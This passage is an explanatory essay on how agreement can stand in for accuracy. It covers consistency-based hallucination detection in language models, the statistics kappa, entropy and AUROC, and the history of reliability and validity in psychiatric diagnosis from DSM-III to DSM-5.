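# When agreement substitutes for accuracy in judging AI outputs

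## Agreement, accuracy and how each is measured

Agreement is the degree to which repeated or separate judgments of the same item match. Accuracy is the share of judgments that match the truth or a stated reference answer. People who evaluate AI systems often measure agreement and treat it as a sign of accuracy, because agreement is easy to compute, while measuring accuracy requires someone to know the answer.

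A language model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model answers "No" to the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" and then answers "No" in three further samples. Most of the replies cite 7 and 13 as divisors and one cites 7 and 19, but 3691 is prime and none of these numbers divides it. If the model gave ten replies and all were "No", a consistency-based detector, which flags an output as doubtful when repeated samples from the model differ, would not flag the wrong answer.

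The same detector does catch errors that vary from one reply to the next. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that names the capital of Canada as Toronto, then Montreal, then Vancouver, then Toronto again. The capital is Ottawa, so all four replies are wrong, and the detector flags them because they disagree.

### Why evaluators use agreement

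Evaluators can measure agreement without an answer key. Many questions people ask models have no recorded answer, and even when one exists, evaluators may not be allowed to see it. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) describes this situation in finance, where compliance rules and proprietary data often prevent evaluators from accessing correct answers.

Agreement is therefore used in several ways. A system can sample many chains of reasoning and return the most common final answer, a technique called self-consistency. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also lists its use in deciding when to pass a question to a more expensive model, how many more samples to draw, and when to decline to answer. These uses all assume that a hard problem usually has several routes to one right answer, while mistakes produce different wrong answers. By the same reasoning,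 a model should give the same answer repeatedly if it has learned a fact and different answers if it hasn't.

If two replies contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, but replies that all agree can still be wrong. Whether their agreement makes a correct answer likely is an empirical question that depends on why they agree.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory has long called these two properties reliability and validity. Reliability is how reproducible a judgment is, and agreement is its usual measure. Validity is whether a measure or category captures what its users want it to capture.

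If a bathroom scale reads three kilograms heavy, a person who weighs 70 kg can step on it ten times and read 73 kg every time. The scale is perfectly reliable, but its reading is wrong. An eleventh weighing would not reveal the error, and neither would a second scale that the factory had set the same way. A brass weight of known mass would reveal it. The brass weight is a validator, meaning evidence gathered independently of a judgment that tests whether the judgment is right.

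Poor reliability limits validity. If a scale reads 64, 71 and 79 kg for the same person within a minute, any one reading is weak evidence of that person's weight. But high reliability alone does not make a reading trustworthy.

Ten replies of "No" about 3691 are like ten readings of 73 kg, except that the model is harder to check. The scale's error is the same for everyone who steps on it, so one brass weight is enough to correct every later reading. A model can be right about one number and wrong about the next, so checking one answer reveals little about another.

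When a model answers the same question many times, accuracy can mean the share of samples that are right or whether the most common answer is right. Ding separates the two. Suppose 30 of 50 samples give the same wrong option and the other 20 give the right one. Agreement is 60 percent and sample accuracy is 40 percent, and a voting system would return the wrong majority answer to its user.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova classify each answer as consistent or inconsistent and as correct or incorrect, which gives four categories. The ten replies about 3691 are consistent and incorrect. Without an answer key, an evaluator can tell which answers are consistent but not which are correct.

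### Where different samples come from

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. It then draws the next token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce different replies on different runs.

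A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the likeliest tokens. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that after the question about 3691 only two tokens have any real chance, "No" at 80 percent and "Yes" at 20 percent, when the temperature is 1. The odds are 4 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, which lifts "No" to 94 percent. Doubling the temperature takes the square root, 2 to 1, and "No" drops to 67 percent. At temperature 0 the system makes no draw at all and takes the likeliest token every time, a procedure known as greedy decoding.

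These shifts have a large effect on measured agreement. In this example, the chance that ten samples all begin with "No" is about 2 percent at temperature 2, 11 percent at temperature 1 and 55 percent at temperature 0.5, although the model itself is unchanged. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature, and researchers use different ones. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compare a greedy answer with fifteen samples at temperature 0.5, while Ding's data consist of fifty samples per question at temperature 1.

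The errors that detectors look for are usually called hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, count any factually incorrect output as a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the model to a student who guesses on a hard exam question instead of leaving it blank. Tan and colleagues avoid the word because they find it ambiguous, and write "error detection" instead.

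Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue for a stricter use, in which only confident incorrectness counts and a reply such as "I don't know" belongs in a separate category. They call a reply confident if it contains no explicit expression of doubt. Confidence in this sense depends on the wording of one reply, whereas consistency is a property of a set of replies, so a model can have one without the other. In the Canada example, the model names each city without hedging but doesn't give the same one each time. Simhi and colleagues also distinguish certainty from knowledge, since a model can give a wrong answer with high certainty even though it answers another phrasing of the question correctly.

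### Kappa: agreement beyond chance

When two raters sort the same outputs into categories, the simplest measure is the percentage on which they match. Some of those matches would occur even if each rater had marked at random. In 1960 Jacob Cohen published a statistic that subtracts them, Cohen's kappa, which psychiatry later took up to measure agreement between clinicians:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

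A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two raters each mark 100 model outputs as "fine" or "faulty".

| | Rater B: fine | Rater B: faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: fine | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: faulty | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

Raters A and B match on 85 of 100 outputs, so observed agreement is 85 percent. Rater A marks 88 percent of outputs as fine and rater B marks 87 percent. If they rated independently, both would say "fine" on 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.56 percent of outputs, and both would say "faulty" on 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.56 percent. Chance agreement is the sum, 78.12 percent. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31.

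The table shows why kappa is only 0.31 when the raters agreed on 85 percent of the outputs. Of the 20 outputs that at least one rater marked as faulty, both raters marked only 5. Most of the agreement comes from outputs that almost any rater would have accepted. If the outputs had been more evenly mixed, with 42 that both raters called fine, 43 that both called faulty and the same 8 and 7 in dispute, observed agreement would still be 85 percent, but chance agreement would be 50 percent and kappa 0.70.

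Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings, and to graded scales where small disagreements should count less than large ones.

Neither statistic depends on whether the labels are correct. If 20 of the 80 outputs that both raters called fine contained an error neither could spot, kappa would still be 0.31. The two sets of labels also don't have to come from people. Kim and colleagues, who classify a model's errors by rephrasing the questions, use kappa to test whether a few paraphrases yield the same classification as the full pool of thirty.

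### Entropy and AUROC

Repeated samples from a model call for a different measure, since there may be dozens of them and no fixed list of categories. Most detectors use Shannon entropy, a number for how spread out a set of answers is. If *p* is the share of samples that give a particular answer, then

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the different answers and the unit is the bit. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) works through a case in which a small model answers a multiple-choice question five times with D, A, B, D and C. The shares are 0.4 for D and 0.2 for each of the others, which gives 1.922 bits. Five identical answers would give zero. For replies in free text the evaluator must first decide which of them amount to the same answer, and semantic entropy is the version that groups them by meaning.

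Papers turn such counts into scores in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly. If three of four answers match, Ding's score is 0.75, the share of samples that give the majority answer. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova divide the entropy by its largest possible value for that number of answers and subtract the result from 1, which gives 0.59. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt yield the same answer, which is 0.5 because three of the six possible pairs match. The lowest possible score also depends on how many answers the question allows. With four options, the majority share can hardly fall below a quarter even if the model picks at random, but on a competition problem whose answer may be any integer from 0 to 999, it can fall close to zero.

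Entropy depends only on the share of replies that give each answer, so swapping every right answer for the same wrong one leaves it unchanged. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two questions, one on a subject that appears often in the model's training data and one on a subject that barely appears there. The model gives five matching replies to each question, so entropy is zero both times, although all five replies to the second question are wrong.

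Researchers commonly measure how well a score such as entropy picks out errors by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error is scored as more doubtful than a randomly chosen correct answer, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers have entropies of 1.9 and 0, and two correct answers have entropies of 0.7 and 0. Pairing each error with each correct answer gives four pairs. The entropy of 1.9 is higher than both correct answers' entropies, which counts as 2. The wrong answer's entropy of 0 is lower than one and ties with the other, which adds 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625. Perfect separation would give 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Assigning every answer the same score also gives 0.5, because every pair is then a tie.

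A consistency-based detector can run without reference labels (the answers that a test treats as correct), but measuring how well it works requires them. Computing an AUROC, for example, requires knowing which answers were wrong.

### Three sources of agreement

In AI work the matching judgments may come from one model sampled repeatedly, from different models, or from raters.

An evaluator testing a single model can repeat the prompt word for word and rely on temperature to vary the answers, or change the prompt while keeping its meaning. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova paraphrase their questions, shuffle and relabel the answer options, and translate the text into Spanish, French or German. The choice of method matters because rewording can change the answer. A model that answered "No" to "Is 3691 a prime number?" answered "Yes" when Zhang, Li and colleagues asked "Is the number 3691 prime?"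 Other errors persist through rewording or reordering. Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options of a medical exam question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B changed its answer with the order, but Llama3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time.

An evaluator who compares different models asks each the same question. In the *SAC3* example, a second model answered that 3691 is prime, and the conflict exposed the first model's mistake. The comparison misses the mistake if the second model makes it too. Models that learned from much the same text may make a shared error, which is a mistake that several judges make from a common cause.

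Raters grade outputs produced by others. They may be people working from written guidelines or language models, known as LLM judges. Companies now often combine several LLM judges into a panel and trust the verdicts they agree on. Ding points out that judges can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as a shared bias, a memorized rule of thumb, or a tendency to favour an option because of its position in the list.

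## How psychiatry made agreement its test of a diagnosis

Psychiatrists had to make judgments they couldn't check against a known answer long before anyone evaluated a language model. A doctor who suspects anaemia can order a blood count, but psychiatrists have no laboratory test for most diagnoses. In *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, Little (1969) called the psychiatrist "the last of the clinicians", who has to rely on the patient's history and on trained senses. Little also endorsed the view that reproducibility matters more than accuracy in scientific data. Over the next decade, American psychiatrists rewrote their diagnostic manual on much the same principle.

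### The crisis over diagnosis

In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Beck, Ward and colleagues (1962) had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients separately. The two doctors chose the same specific diagnosis for 54 percent of the patients, a higher rate than comparable studies had found. When both doctors felt certain, they agreed 81 percent of the time.

Comparisons between countries were more troubling. According to Little, admission statistics showed a rate of schizophrenia about 50 percent higher in the United States than in England and Wales, while first admissions for manic-depressive psychosis were nine times as common in England and Wales. Either the two populations had different illnesses or their doctors used the same words differently. The US-UK Diagnostic Project, founded in 1965 according to Gurland, Sharpe and colleagues, set out to explain the gap. Its researchers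 interviewed hospital patients with a semi-structured questionnaire, showed videotaped interviews to psychiatrists in both countries and went through case records. In an overview of the project, Gurland concluded that the gap arose because hospital doctors in the two countries were applying different criteria.

American and British psychiatrists who watched the videotapes of eight patients disagreed sharply about some of them. American psychiatrists used "schizophrenia" for part of what the British called depression, and for many patients the British would have diagnosed with mania, a neurosis or a personality disorder. Two American doctors who had learned the same broad concept could therefore agree about a patient, and in a study confined to New York, their agreement would have counted as a success.

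The diagnosis of schizophrenia also changed over time within a single hospital. At the New York State Psychiatric Institute, doctors diagnosed it in 28 percent of 64 patients sampled from 1932–1941 and 77 percent of 64 sampled from 1947–1956. When sixteen American-trained psychiatrists later rediagnosed both groups, they found schizophrenia in 42 percent of the earlier group and 47 percent of the later one. A British-trained psychiatrist found it in 31 and 19 percent, respectively. The rise in the hospital's own figures probably came from a change in its doctors' idea of schizophrenia rather than in its patients.

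The best-known attack on psychiatric diagnosis came from the psychologist David Rosenhan in 1973. *DSM and the Death of Phenomenology in America* (Andreasen, 2006) recounts how eight healthy "pseudopatients" gained admission to psychiatric hospitals with minimal complaints, such as having heard a voice say "thud". They then behaved normally, yet stayed for an average of 19 days and left with a diagnosis of schizophrenia in remission. The journalist Susannah Cahalan later cast doubt on the study in *The Great Pretender* (2019), reporting that Rosenhan's own hospital record listed more serious symptoms than the published paper did and that most of the other pseudopatients could not be traced.

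Even at face value, Rosenhan's result showed poor accuracy rather than poor agreement. Doctors at different hospitals heard similar complaints and reached the same wrong diagnosis, an error that a higher kappa would not have exposed. Little described a similar result from an earlier experiment by Temerlin, who played psychiatrists a recorded interview with a healthy man after telling them that two eminent colleagues thought the man was psychotic. Fifteen of the 25 psychiatrists diagnosed psychosis, and the other ten diagnosed a milder disorder. In a control group that heard no such suggestion, nobody diagnosed psychosis.

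In *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (1974), the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss recalculated the results of earlier studies as kappas, which measure agreement. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) lists the results as 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for affective disorders, the group that includes depression and mania. Spitzer and Fleiss counted only values above 0.7 as satisfactory, and they concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good".

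They acknowledged that reliability did not guarantee validity but treated it as a necessary first step. Psychiatrists could also measure reliability straight away, without knowing what caused any of the disorders.

### Explicit criteria

Spitzer and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to the rules clinicians used to turn what they knew about a patient into a diagnosis. Two psychiatrists might notice the same symptoms and still differ over which ones a diagnosis required and which ruled it out, so the remedy was to write those rules down.

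Researchers first wrote diagnostic criteria for their own studies. A group led by John Feighner published a set in 1972, and the Research Diagnostic Criteria followed later in the decade, along with a structured interview with set questions for clinicians to ask. Andreasen credits this work to a few institutions, including Washington University in St. Louis and the New York State Psychiatric Institute, that had kept close ties with British psychiatry. Psychoanalysts led most of American psychiatry at the time and generally regarded classification as fruitless.

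Spitzer then chaired the task force that wrote the third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM-III, published in 1980. It replaced the second edition's general descriptions with explicit criteria, and the text grew from 38 pages to 295. Andreasen recalls that the task force wanted the greatest possible reliability and emphasized validity much less. The manual's introduction acknowledged that most of the criteria rested on clinical judgment and had not yet been fully validated.

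The DSM-5 definition of alcohol use disorder, published in 2013, is a simple example of how a checklist raises agreement. Without a list, one clinician might diagnose only patients who suffer withdrawal, while another might diagnose anyone who has lost a job because of drinking. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) describes the rule that replaced such personal standards. The clinician checks for eleven symptoms and makes the diagnosis if the patient has at least two. The disorder is classed as moderate with four or five symptoms and severe with six or more.

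Suppose a patient has five of the eleven symptoms, and each of two clinicians independently misses any given symptom one time in five but never records one that is absent. They will write down the same list only 15 percent of the time. But each will find at least the two symptoms needed for a diagnosis 99 percent of the time, so they will almost always agree on the diagnosis even when their lists differ.

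Requiring a minimum number of symptoms does not produce reliable agreement about patients near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is two symptoms and each clinician independently notices any given symptom 80 percent of the time. If a patient has exactly two symptoms, a clinician will notice both only 64 percent of the time, and two clinicians will reach the same conclusion in only 54 percent of cases. The cut-off itself is a convention. Raising it to three would still give 89 percent agreement on a patient with five symptoms, but these agreement rates do not help decide which cut-off better identifies people with a disorder.

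### The DSM-III field trials

In *DSM-III field trials* (1979), Spitzer, Forman and Nee tested a draft of the new manual on 281 adult patients. Some pairs of clinicians rated a single joint interview, and others interviewed the patient separately. DSM-III divided an assessment into parts called axes, with most mental disorders on axis I and personality disorders and specific developmental disorders on axis II. The second part of *DSM-III field trials* (1979) covered two further ratings, the severity of the stresses in a patient's life (axis IV) and the patient's best level of functioning in the past year (axis V).

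| | Kappa, joint interview | Kappa, separate interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Axis I: most mental disorders | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Axis II: personality and developmental disorders | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Axis IV: severity of stresses | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Axis V: best functioning in the past year | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The published manual gave higher figures for some diagnoses. Boberg and colleagues cite 0.81 for schizophrenia and 0.83 for affective disorders, the latter roughly double the 1974 figure. They also cite an overall kappa of 0.72 for axis I, which lies between the two in the 1979 paper, so a reference to "the" DSM-III kappa is ambiguous unless it specifies which one.

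It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the criteria. Spitzer, Forman and Nee listed several possible causes, including changes to the classification, the separation of axis I from axis II and fuller descriptions of each disorder. Studies that used explicit criteria or structured interviews before DSM-III had mixed results. In a 1977 study by Helzer and colleagues, kappa was 0.82 for mania and 0.76 for anxiety, but 0.58 for schizophrenia, almost exactly the value Spitzer and Fleiss had calculated for it from older studies.

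Clinicians outside the trials did not necessarily think in the new terms either. *Diagnosing schizophrenia in 1980* reports a survey mailed to 1,227 American psychiatrists as DSM-III appeared. There were only four categories of symptoms that at least half of the 301 respondents agreed were indicative of schizophrenia. They agreed little on combinations of symptoms, including the combination in DSM-III. Younger respondents' views tended to be closer to the manual.

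### How study design inflates agreement

In all four rows of the table, clinicians who rated a joint interview agreed more than those who interviewed separately. The statistician Helena Chmura Kraemer, who worked on the later DSM-5 trials, and her colleagues explained this pattern by ranking reliability studies according to how much variation they allowed. Patients may describe the same illness differently on different days, and clinicians may interpret the same description differently.

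Agreement should be highest when one rater judges the same material twice, for example by rewatching a recording after forgetting the first verdict. The patient's words and the rater's standards are the same both times. Agreement should be lower when two raters judge the same material, because their standards may differ, and lowest when two clinicians hold separate interviews, because they may also ask different questions and the patient may give different answers. If one clinician interviews the patient while the other observes, and the interviewer never asks about past episodes of mania, neither hears about them. The two may then agree on a diagnosis of depression that a separate interview would have called into question.

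The same ordering appears elsewhere in medicine. Kappas are commonly between 0.6 and 0.8 when one doctor reads the same test result twice, and usually between 0.4 and 0.6 when two doctors read the same result. Studies with two separate examinations are rare. In one, doctors judged anaemia from the lining of the eyelid, with kappas from 0.36 to 0.60. For various findings of pelvic examinations, kappas ranged from 0.07 to 0.26.

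Kappa also depends on which patients are in the sample. If the two imaginary clinicians with the alcohol checklist assessed a sample in which half the patients had five symptoms and half had none, their kappa would be 0.99. If a third of the patients had five symptoms, a third had two and a third had none, the same clinicians using the same checklist would have a kappa of 0.68. Clinicians disagree most about borderline patients, so a study that leaves them out can report a higher kappa.

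Regier and colleagues write that the trials for DSM-IV (1994) used carefully selected patients, highly trained clinicians and structured research interviews, and that in many reliability tests two clinicians watched the same videotape. The trials' organisers mainly wanted to know how the new criteria would change the number of people diagnosed. In *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, Kirk objects that the American Psychiatric Association gave DSM-IV its final approval in 1993, before anyone had published the results of its reliability studies.

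### The DSM-5 field trials

For DSM-5, the association chose the most demanding of these designs. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes trials at eleven sites, seven for adults and four for children. A first interview was completed by 2,246 patients, and more than 86 percent of them returned for a second. The organisers randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians who had never met the patient. Neither clinician knew the other's diagnosis or the diagnosis that had brought the patient into the study.

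The second interview took place four hours to two weeks after the first. The organisers judged this gap long enough to treat the two diagnoses as independent, and short enough that few patients would fall ill or recover in between. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way and then completed a computerised checklist of criteria. They had about as much training as any clinician could expect after the manual came out. Patients with several disorders or an unclear presentation stayed in the sample.

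Studying rare disorders would have required large random samples. If 5 percent of a clinic's patients have a disorder, a random sample needs about 560 people to include the 28 cases required for a precise estimate of kappa. So the organisers sampled more heavily from patients who already had a relevant diagnosis or suggestive symptoms, then weighted the results to match each clinic's real mix of patients.

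The trials used a version of kappa that equals the chance that a second clinician makes a diagnosis when the first has made it, minus the chance that the second makes it when the first has not. At the Houston site, kappa for major depression was 0.25 and 36 percent of patients had the diagnosis. These figures imply that the second clinician had a 52 percent chance of diagnosing depression if the first had diagnosed it, and a 27 percent chance if the first had not. For post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at the same site, the chances were 82 and 13 percent.

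Regier and colleagues report results precise enough to interpret for 23 diagnoses, 15 in adults and eight in children. These are some of the adult results:

| Diagnosis | Kappa (95% interval) | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 (0.68 to 0.88) | 0.80, 0.75 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) | 0.69, 0.63 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 (0.45 to 0.67) | 0.73, 0.27 |
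| Schizophrenia | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 0.50, 0.39 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 (0.27 to 0.54) | one site only |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 (0.20 to 0.35) | 0.42, 0.27, 0.25, 0.13 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 (0.02 to 0.36) | one site only |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 0.00 (−0.10 to 0.09) | 0.19, −0.04 |

Clinicians agreed on mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a new proposal, no more often than chance would predict. The low figures for major depression and generalized anxiety disorder were more worrying because both were common, established diagnoses. The criteria for depression had not changed since DSM-IV, and the old and new criteria for generalized anxiety disorder gave similar kappas, so Regier and colleagues used these two disorders to gauge how the tougher design affected agreement. If they are right, clinicians in ordinary practice may never have agreed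 on depression as often as earlier trials implied.

They also point to patients with several disorders at once. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression, alcohol use disorder and generalized anxiety in the same patient, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. The two would agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three diagnoses, much as the Houston results suggest. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial that accompanied the results, adds that the criteria for major depression cover people ranging from gravely disabled patients to many who never seek treatment. It also notes that the trials did not test whether diagnoses become more reliable when one clinician follows a patient over time.

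Kappa varied so much between sites that a single figure for each diagnosis is hard to defend. For bipolar I disorder, it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, with the same criteria. Among children, the new diagnosis of disruptive mood dysregulation disorder scored 0.49 at a site with mostly inpatients, and 0.06 and 0.11 at two sites with mostly outpatients. The strong result for PTSD comes from two Texas sites that served military veterans, where the condition was common. A kappa measures how well particular clinicians agreed when they applied the criteria to particular patients, and it may not carry over to other clinics.

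### The dispute over what counts as good

Psychiatrists argued about how to interpret these numbers before the results came out. In January 2012 Kraemer and colleagues proposed more modest expectations, based on what doctors achieve in other fields. Spitzer and two colleagues from the DSM-III era objected in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, 2012). They pointed to the 0.66 from separate interviews in the DSM-III trials as proof that clinicians in ordinary practice could reach at least 0.6. They also disputed the comparison with medicine. One of the cited studies, on skin infections in children, had found kappas of 0.39 to 0.43, and its authors had called that reliability poor.

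Kraemer and colleagues replied that the DSM-III figures were probably too high. They said that clinicians in those trials had chosen which patients to assess, and that the organisers had trusted the two clinicians to work independently and report every result. The samples were also small, and only three diagnostic groups in the separate interviews had at least 25 cases. Their kappas were 0.54 for personality disorders, 0.59 for all affective disorders and 0.65 for major affective disorders. Four diagnoses had a perfect kappa of 1.00, each based on three cases or fewer. Kraemer and colleagues argued that an overall figure averaging such results has no clear meaning.

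Accounts differ on how patients were chosen for the DSM-III trials. Regier, Kraemer and colleagues write that the trials used a random sampling strategy, but according to the 2012 reply, clinicians picked the patients themselves. "Random" in the later paper may mean only that the organisers did not sample extra patients with rare disorders, as the DSM-5 team did. Clinicians who can choose their patients may favour clear cases. A truly random sample would remove that objection and leave the small numbers and weak blinding as the main problems. Because the sampling is unclear, 0.66 is a poor benchmark for later trials.

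The standards themselves also changed:

| Kappa | Earlier standard | Kraemer and colleagues, January 2012 | Label in the DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | good | "almost miraculous" | excellent |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | good only above 0.7 | "cause for celebration" | very good |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | below the level for good | a realistic goal | good |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | poor | acceptable | questionable |
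| below 0.2 | poor | no label | unacceptable |

The earlier standard combines Fleiss's rule that kappas below 0.4 are poor with the 0.7 threshold that Spitzer and Williams used in the DSM-III trials. Kraemer and colleagues considered Fleiss's rule premature because he set it when few people had experience with kappa. They defended values between 0.2 and 0.4 mainly for rare disorders, where a little random error can obscure a weak signal. The final trial reports were stricter and labelled that range "questionable".

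Even so, Spitzer and Fleiss considered schizophrenia's kappa of 0.57 unsatisfactory in 1974, and 0.46 counted as "good" in 2013. Kraemer and colleagues reasonably argued that separate interviews should be held to a lower standard than shared recordings. But a reader who sees only the labels would think agreement on schizophrenia had improved.

In 2025, Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases from a list of 30 disorders in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification. All doctors given a case read the same text, so differences in what patients said or what clinicians asked could not lower agreement. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.48, and two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55 percent of the time. The survey did not tell doctors to work through the diagnostic criteria, so the result reflects their usual judgment more than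 the criteria. Psychiatrists agreed with one another only slightly more than trainees did, and the difference could have been chance. Agreement depended far more on the case. For one patient, 94 percent of doctors chose bipolar disorder, while for another, 41 percent chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37 percent chose schizophrenia.

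## What agreement did and did not show about psychiatric diagnoses

Even if every doctor in the survey by Boberg and colleagues had chosen the same diagnosis for a case, that would not have shown that the diagnosis corresponds to a distinct illness. Testing this requires a validator, such as a laboratory finding or a record of how patients fared years later. Eli Robins and Samuel Guze of Washington University in St. Louis published a plan for collecting such evidence ten years before DSM-III, in *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970).

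### Testing a diagnosis against outside evidence

Robins and Guze proposed five phases for validating a psychiatric diagnosis. Researchers describe the disorder, including its symptoms, who tends to get it and what typically brings it on. They look for laboratory findings, including results from psychological tests, X-rays and post-mortems. They write exclusion rules that separate the disorder from others. They follow patients over time to see whether the illness takes a similar course, and study relatives to see whether it runs in families. Rodríguez Puente (2026), in *The DSM validation method and its decision points*, notes that description and exclusion are steps in defining a category, while the laboratory, follow-up and family studies supply evidence about it.

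Researchers were supposed to reconsider the definition of a diagnosis when a study gave disappointing results. If half the patients with a diagnosis recovered within a year and the other half stayed ill for life, the group might contain two illnesses. Robins and Guze applied this reasoning to schizophrenia. Their follow-up and family studies separated patients with a good prognosis from those with a poor one, and they argued that the first group had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia. Two clinicians could have agreed on "schizophrenia" for every one of these patients, and nobody could have detected the mixture from their kappa.

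Kendell and Jablensky (2003) pointed out a flaw in the method in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*. Robins and Guze assumed that mental disorders are separate things, so they took a high rate of a disorder among patients' relatives as strong evidence that it was a real entity. But tallness also runs in families, and no gap in the population separates tall people from everyone else. A family study can show that a diagnosis is informative without showing that its boundary is in the right place, or that a boundary exists.

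In 1980 the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler expanded the list to eight validators, which cover evidence from before, during and after the diagnosis. Some are less independent of the diagnosis than others. Diagnostic consistency over time, for example, is itself a form of agreement, and a clinician who has read the patient's file may repeat the earlier label. Follow-up studies can also become circular, because a diagnosis that requires six months of illness will tend to select people who stay ill. Kendell and Jablensky observe that the DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia predicts outcome well largely because it already requires some degree of chronicity.

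### The charge that psychiatry traded validity for reliability

Andreasen, who served on the DSM-III task force, later concluded that "validity has been sacrificed to achieve reliability". She thought the manual gave researchers a shared set of names for disorders, but probably the wrong one. Steven Hyman, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001, objected mainly to the timing. He argued in *The diagnosis of mental disorders* (2010) that psychiatrists concentrated on reliability while the science was still "embryonic" and could not yet supply valid definitions.

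Thomas Insel, a later director of NIMH, repeated the charge in *Transforming Diagnosis* (Insel, 2013), published that April, a few weeks before DSM-5 came out. He wrote that every edition of the DSM had been reliable, but that its weakness was a lack of validity. He likened diagnosing with the DSM to classifying physical diseases by the nature of a patient's chest pain. Two doctors might agree that a pain is sharp and gets worse with each breath, and still not know whether the patient has a blood clot in the lung or a passing infection.

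Some diagnostic rules that clinicians could apply consistently may have fitted patients badly. Psychiatrists have long regarded schizophrenia, for example, as a chronic illness. In a later essay, *Psychiatric diagnosis*, Hyman recounts that the manual's developers found the word "chronic" too vague and required at least six months of illness instead. Clinicians can apply a six-month threshold more uniformly than the word "chronic", but Hyman objects that they can rarely date the onset of schizophrenia to the month. The rule also left out patients who had been ill for less than six months, so the manual gave them a separate diagnosis, schizophreniform disorder, which Hyman considers a "filler" category.

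Kendell and Jablensky trace the same distinction to Robins and Guze's evidence on good and poor prognosis. The two accounts are compatible, because follow-up data may have justified separating two groups of patients without justifying a cutoff at six months.

Precise criteria also left many patients without a specific diagnosis, so clinicians gave them a residual label, "not otherwise specified". According to Hyman, clinicians diagnosing eating disorders under DSM-IV used this label more often than anorexia nervosa or bulimia.

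Flexible checklists created a different problem. Because a checklist requires only a minimum number of symptoms, patients with different symptoms can share a diagnosis. DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms for major depression, and one of them must be low mood or loss of interest. Of the 256 ways to have five or more of the nine symptoms, 29 include neither low mood nor loss of interest. That leaves 227 qualifying combinations, the figure Montero-Espinoza (2025) cites in *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*. Two patients can qualify with only one symptom in common. The shared diagnosis therefore guarantees little about which symptoms a patient has, though the counts don't show whether different combinations have different causes.

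Clinicians can reach a high kappa on a diagnosis whether the patients who receive it have one disorder or several. In the DSM-5 field trials, they agreed well on both major neurocognitive disorder and PTSD. Major neurocognitive disorder includes Alzheimer's disease, one of the few psychiatric disorders that doctors define by pathology. But in *The NIMH Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) Project* (2014), Insel cites studies in which people diagnosed with PTSD were at opposite extremes in how strongly they startle. PTSD might therefore be two biologically different disorders, although people with a single disorder can also differ in how they respond.

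### How the categories shaped later evidence

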